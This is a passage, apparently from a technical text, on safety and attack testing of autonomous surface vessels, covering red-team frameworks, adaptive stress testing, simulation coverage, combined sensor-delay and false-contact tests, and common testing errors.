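In red-team testing, a group of specialists attacks the system with its owner's permission. The Plymouth experiments on the USV Bauza were a trial of a red-team framework called RED-AI, which Walter and colleagues designed for systems that use AI. It has the following stages:

1. Agree with the owner on the scope, the rules, the risks and how to disclose any weaknesses.
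2. Gather public and internal information, and build a threat model from it.
3. Try attacks on the model at every stage of its life, from training to retirement.
4. Rank the attacks by how easy they are, what the attacker gains and how much harm they do.
5. Report the results with suggested remedies, including anything the team could not test.
6. Test again after the owner has made changes, and repeat this as new attacks appear.

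In the information-gathering stage, before anyone attacked the camera, the team found that Bauza's detector had no defence against adversarial inputs and no second type of sensor to check it. The marine station's software inventory also did not list the detector, so someone fixing a known flaw in a shared library might not have known to update the detector. The detector's labels and confidence scores went ashore over the data link, where an eavesdropper could use them to refine an attack.

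Ranking the attacks also saved effort. The team decided not to test ways of stealing the model, because an attacker could cheaply build a similar one and the original's training pictures contained nothing sensitive.

The trial is weaker evidence for the framework than for the attacks. Bauza had no relevant defences, so a competent team might have found the same weaknesses without RED-AI. Walter and colleagues left the reporting and retesting stages out of their published account, so it doesn't show whether any remedy worked. They tested only the camera system and left radar and AIS to future work.

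### Why good components can make an unsafe vessel

Suppose two camera detectors each process ten pictures a second. One misses every tenth picture, so the vessel never goes more than 0.2 seconds without a detection. The other misses only one picture in 100, but over five minutes all 30 of its misses come in a row, during a burst of glare. The second detector misses fewer pictures but is more dangerous, because the two fast boats in the earlier example would close by 85 metres during its longest gap, compared with 6 metres during the first detector's.

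A miss can also be harmless, for instance if the boat is moving away or the radar is already tracking it. A component test counts that miss the same as one that causes a collision.

Small errors in several components can combine. At 12 knots, the USV in the earlier example would begin to turn away from the 20-knot boat with 120 metres left, and it needs 100. If it detected the boat 15 metres later, took 1 second longer to process its data or took 1 second longer to steer, it would still have at least 100 metres. If all three happened together, it would have 72 metres and would hit the boat, even if three suppliers had each delivered a part within its tolerance.

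Component tests are still worth running because they are cheap and help locate faults, but the pass conditions have to apply to the whole vessel. The limits below are illustrative.

| Hazard | What to measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a real vessel | Smallest separation | At least 20 m in every run |
| Late response | Longest reaction time | Shorter than the time budget |
| Grounding on a false position | Largest distance off track | Less than the width of safe water beside the track |
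| Luring by invented ships | Unnecessary manoeuvres and total detour | No turn towards a charted danger |
| Late warning | Time from the start of the attack to the alarm | A safe manoeuvre or fallback state is still available |

The time taken to detect an attack is hard to interpret without knowing how long the attack takes to cause harm. If a false position drifts at 0.3 metres per second and the safe water extends 200 metres beside the track, the vessel reaches the edge in about 11 minutes. A detector that takes 12 minutes to raise the alarm does so only after the vessel has run aground.

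Average reaction times can also hide slow responses. If the USV usually responds in 12 seconds but takes 22 in one encounter out of 20, its average is 12.5 seconds, yet it would exceed a time budget of 20 seconds in 5 percent of encounters. A test of 20 encounters would have a 36 percent chance of missing the slow response, so testers should look for the conditions that cause the longest delay rather than wait for them to occur by chance.

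Testers can count unnecessary manoeuvres by running the same simulated encounter twice with the same random numbers, once with the attack and once without. Any difference in the vessel's path is then the effect of the attack. This count matters because a vessel that stops whenever its sensors disagree will score well on distance from other vessels but be almost useless.

### Searching for failures automatically

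If an encounter has six variables, such as the vessels' speeds and headings, and each takes ten values, there are a million combinations. Simulating them all at 6 seconds each would take one computer 69 days. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* argues that sea trials alone can't establish safety and that testers also need large-scale simulation, with software that looks for encounters the system handles badly.

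Adaptive stress testing is one way to direct such a search. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype system that prevents mid-air collisions. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation and receives a score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

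Here $R_E$ is a large reward, $d$ is how far the run was from a failure, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in situation $s$. The distance term guides the program towards near misses. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program favours the most likely series of events that ends in failure.

*Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) describes an early maritime use of the method, on a small passenger ferry. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel extended it to encounters with several vessels in their paper *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*. They tested an earlier version of the software for milliAmpere 2, an electric ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim during a three-week trial in 2022. The software keeps the ferry on a fixed path and avoids other vessels only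 by changing speed.

Once a second, the program chose a speed and heading for each other vessel and an error for the ferry's tracker. In 50,000 runs it caused 4,493 collisions, or 9.0 percent. A second version, which could not read the simulator's internal state and chose only the random seed, caused 4,035, or 8.1 percent. An outside tester could therefore find collisions almost as well without seeing the manufacturer's software.

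In one of the collisions, a boat crossing ahead turned towards the ferry 7 seconds before impact, and the ferry kept an almost constant speed. In another, two boats trapped the ferry between them. The tracker updates only every 4 seconds. At the 52-second update, the ferry was trying to pass behind one boat, which then turned sharply and blocked the way. They collided at 55.6 seconds, 0.4 seconds before the next update. Testing only the tracker's accuracy would not have revealed this failure.

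The 8 and 9 percent aren't estimates of how often the ferry would collide in service, because the program was designed to cause collisions and many of the boats behaved irrationally. Some of the collisions may also have been near misses, because a "collision" meant entering a zone that extended 22.5 to 32.5 metres from the other vessel to allow for both hulls and a safety margin.

At first, most of the failures were boats ramming the ferry while it was stationary. Vatle and colleagues excluded these because they didn't consider them failures of the collision-avoidance system. That is reasonable for a city ferry, but testers of a USV that may meet hostile boats should count such cases separately, because they show where stopping is a dangerous fallback.

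For a test against attack, the score should also ignore the probability of falsified inputs and allow any disturbance within the limits of the threat model. It can still use probabilities for weather, ordinary noise and honest traffic. If a sensor error follows a bell curve, an error of three standard deviations lowers the score by 4.5 compared with no error, and ten such errors lower it by 45. But an attacker may find ten errors no harder to produce than one, as with repeated false echoes.

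### Covering the whole range of encounters

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures but doesn't establish how much of the range it has covered. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) addresses this in a study of collision avoidance on a small, fast vessel. Temporal logic turns a requirement into a formula that a computer can check throughout a run. For the requirement "always stay at least $d_{min}$ away", the result is

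$$\rho = \min_t \,\bigl(d(t) - d_{min}\bigr).$$

A positive $\rho$ means the system met the requirement, and its size is the margin. The study defined such requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the mission and following the COLREGs.

A Gaussian process then estimates $\rho$ for encounters that nobody has simulated, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. If a boat at 10 knots left a margin of 40 metres and one at 12 knots left 36, the model might predict 38 metres at 11 knots with little uncertainty, and the computer can skip that case. It runs the encounters with the lowest predicted margins or the greatest uncertainty, and stops when it finds a failure or when the estimates reach the chosen level of confidence across the whole range. The study reports that the method did this in a feasible time and found failures that would have been hard to find by hand or by testing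 every combination.

The estimate is least reliable where the margin changes abruptly. If a radar track arrives just too late for one planning run, it has to wait for the next, so an extra delay of 0.1 seconds can become 5 seconds. A model based on the assumption that neighbouring cases have similar results can miss a narrow band of failures like this. Testers should therefore include the timing of each sensor and planning cycle among the variables, and run extra cases around the start of each cycle.

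Porres and colleagues describe another approach, in which a neural network learns which encounters are likely to be difficult and selects those for simulation. They used it to create 6,000 scenarios for testing a learned collision-avoidance policy, and most were difficult. This makes testing more efficient, but the share of difficult scenarios doesn't show how many kinds of failure the search missed.

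### When a search finds no failure

If testers draw $n$ encounters at random from the traffic a vessel will meet and none ends in a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 50,000 runs, the formula gives 0.006 percent. It does not apply to an adaptive search, which chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones. It also does not bound an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker does not choose encounters at random.

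A search that finds no failures shows only that one program, in a given number of runs with a given set of disturbances, did not make one simulated vessel fail. It cannot find failures caused by disturbances outside that set. Vatle and colleagues point out that their search would not report a stationary object in the ferry's path as a problem, because the search looked only for collisions and the ferry would stop safely in front of the object, possibly forever.

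Before relying on a search that finds no failures, testers can check that it detects a known fault. They can weaken the software, for example by making it ignore every third radar track, and run the search on that version. If the search misses the fault, finding no failures in the real version is weak evidence that the software is safe. A related method from Lee looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. Testers could use it to compare a vessel with and without a new defence and find cases that the defence makes worse.

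Researchers have also begun to search for failures in what a vessel perceives. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Situational Awareness for an Autonomous Passenger Ferry* reports promising results but says the method's ability to find unforeseen failures needs further study. Finding such failures is the main difficulty with attacks, since designers have usually prepared for the failures they foresee.

### A combined test for the fast USV

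The following plan uses the earlier head-on encounter, in which the USV first detects a 20-knot boat at 400 metres and must begin to turn with at least 100 metres left. The USV's calculated speed limit of 14 knots left no margin, so any disturbance at that speed would cause a failure. The test therefore starts at 8 knots. The boats close at 14.4 metres per second, which gives the USV 20.8 seconds to begin its turn.

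With no missed radar scans, the USV confirms the track in 7.5 seconds, plans in 5 and steers in 2, a total of 14.5. (The earlier figure of 17 seconds allowed for one missed scan.) The testers then add three disturbances:

- They hold back the sensor data by a fixed delay and lengthen it in steps of half a second.
- They remove one radar scan before the system has confirmed the boat's track, which costs 2.5 seconds.
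- They add a false contact where the USV was about to turn, so that the planner has to abandon its first choice and wait for its next run. The example assumes this costs 5 seconds.

For each combination, they record the delay at which the USV begins its turn too late.

| Other disturbances | Added delay at which separation fails |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 s |
| One radar scan removed | 3.8 s |
| False contact | 1.3 s |
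| Both | Fails with no added delay |

The system passes when a 2-second delay, a missing scan and a false contact are tested separately. It fails when the false contact is combined with either the delay or the missing scan. An attacker has no reason to use only one at a time, and bad weather can cause a missing scan without any action by the attacker.

If adding up the delays always gave the right answer, nobody would need to run the test. But the cost of a disturbance depends on when it happens. Under the three-in-four rule for confirming a track, the loss of two radar scans in a row has very different effects:

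| When the two scans are lost | Time to confirm the track |
|---|---|
| Before the first echo | 12.5 s |
| After the first echo | 15 s |
| After the second echo | 17.5 s |
| After the third echo | 7.5 s, as if no scan were lost |

With 7 seconds for planning and steering, the USV would pass in the first and last cases and fail in the other two. Testers can't distinguish these cases by the radar's average rate of missed scans. Disturbances also affect each other. If only the radar data arrive 2 seconds late, radar shows the boat about 20 metres behind its AIS position, and a strict cross-check might treat the real boat as false.

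The testers therefore need to vary the timing. Suppose they try 13 delays, every way of losing up to two of the first seven scans, and either no false contact or one on either bow at any of those scans. Testing every combination with 50 different alignments of the radar and planning cycles would take 282,750 runs. At 6 seconds each, 20 computers would finish in about a day. If the testers also vary the boat's course and speed, they will need an automated search.

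The designer can use the result to set an operating limit. If the USV must withstand a 2-second delay, one missing scan and a false contact together, its reaction time is 24 seconds and its highest safe speed falls to about 4 knots. To keep 8 knots, it would have to detect the boat at about 446 metres instead of 400. The designer can then weigh the price of a better radar against travelling at half the speed.

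The testers should also run each false contact without the real boat, to catch a USV that passes the combined test by turning away from everything. The search by Vatle and colleagues comes close to a combined test because it varied tracker errors and the movements of other vessels together, but it did not lengthen the delays or add false contacts.

### From simulation to the sea

Porres and colleagues describe three levels of testing that Perera proposed. At the lowest level, all vessels are simulated. At the next, a real or model vessel sails in restricted waters and avoids simulated ships. At the highest, all vessels are real and the test is in the open sea.

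The middle level suits attack tests well, because a real hull and real sensors respond to a danger that can't hurt anyone. Testers should feed false contacts and positions into the vessel's software, because false radio signals could mislead other ships nearby. Data fed in this way bypasses the receiver and antenna, so those need separate tests in a shielded laboratory.

The main use of a sea trial is to check the simulator. If the radar detects a small boat at 350 metres in waves when the simulation used 400, the testers have to correct the value and repeat the runs. They should also sail some of the encounters that came closest to failure in simulation, with a person ready to take control. A sea trial can't replace the simulations, because 30 successful encounters would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 percent.

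### Common errors in attack tests

The most serious error in testing is to use an attack that wasn't designed to get past the defence. In the Data Fusion Cyber Resilience experiments, for example, the attackers did not try to satisfy the checks on position and size. A new defence will nearly always stop an attack designed before it existed. A fair test gives the red team the defence's rules and time to work around them. If they still fail, the result is evidence about the defence and not just about the attackers' lack of information.

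Timing the software on a desktop computer is a mistake because the onboard computer is often slower, may reduce its speed when hot, and runs the detector, tracker and planner at the same time. A desktop test could therefore miss the growing picture queue described earlier. The final timing runs should use the onboard computer with every program running and the sensors producing data at their maximum rate. Even in real time, 300 one-minute encounters take only five hours.

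Other errors also make a system look safer than it is:

- The simulation gives the planner the exact position and speed of every vessel, as in the tests of the three-layer system for the Telemetron.
- The testers tune the software on the same encounters that they later use to judge it.
- Each run starts with an empty tracker, although a real attack may begin when the tracker is already full.
- The attack always begins at the same point in the radar's rotation.
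- The testers discard runs that crash or exceed their time limit, which may be the runs in which the vessel would have failed.
- Nobody repeats the tests after a software update, a new antenna or a retrained detector.
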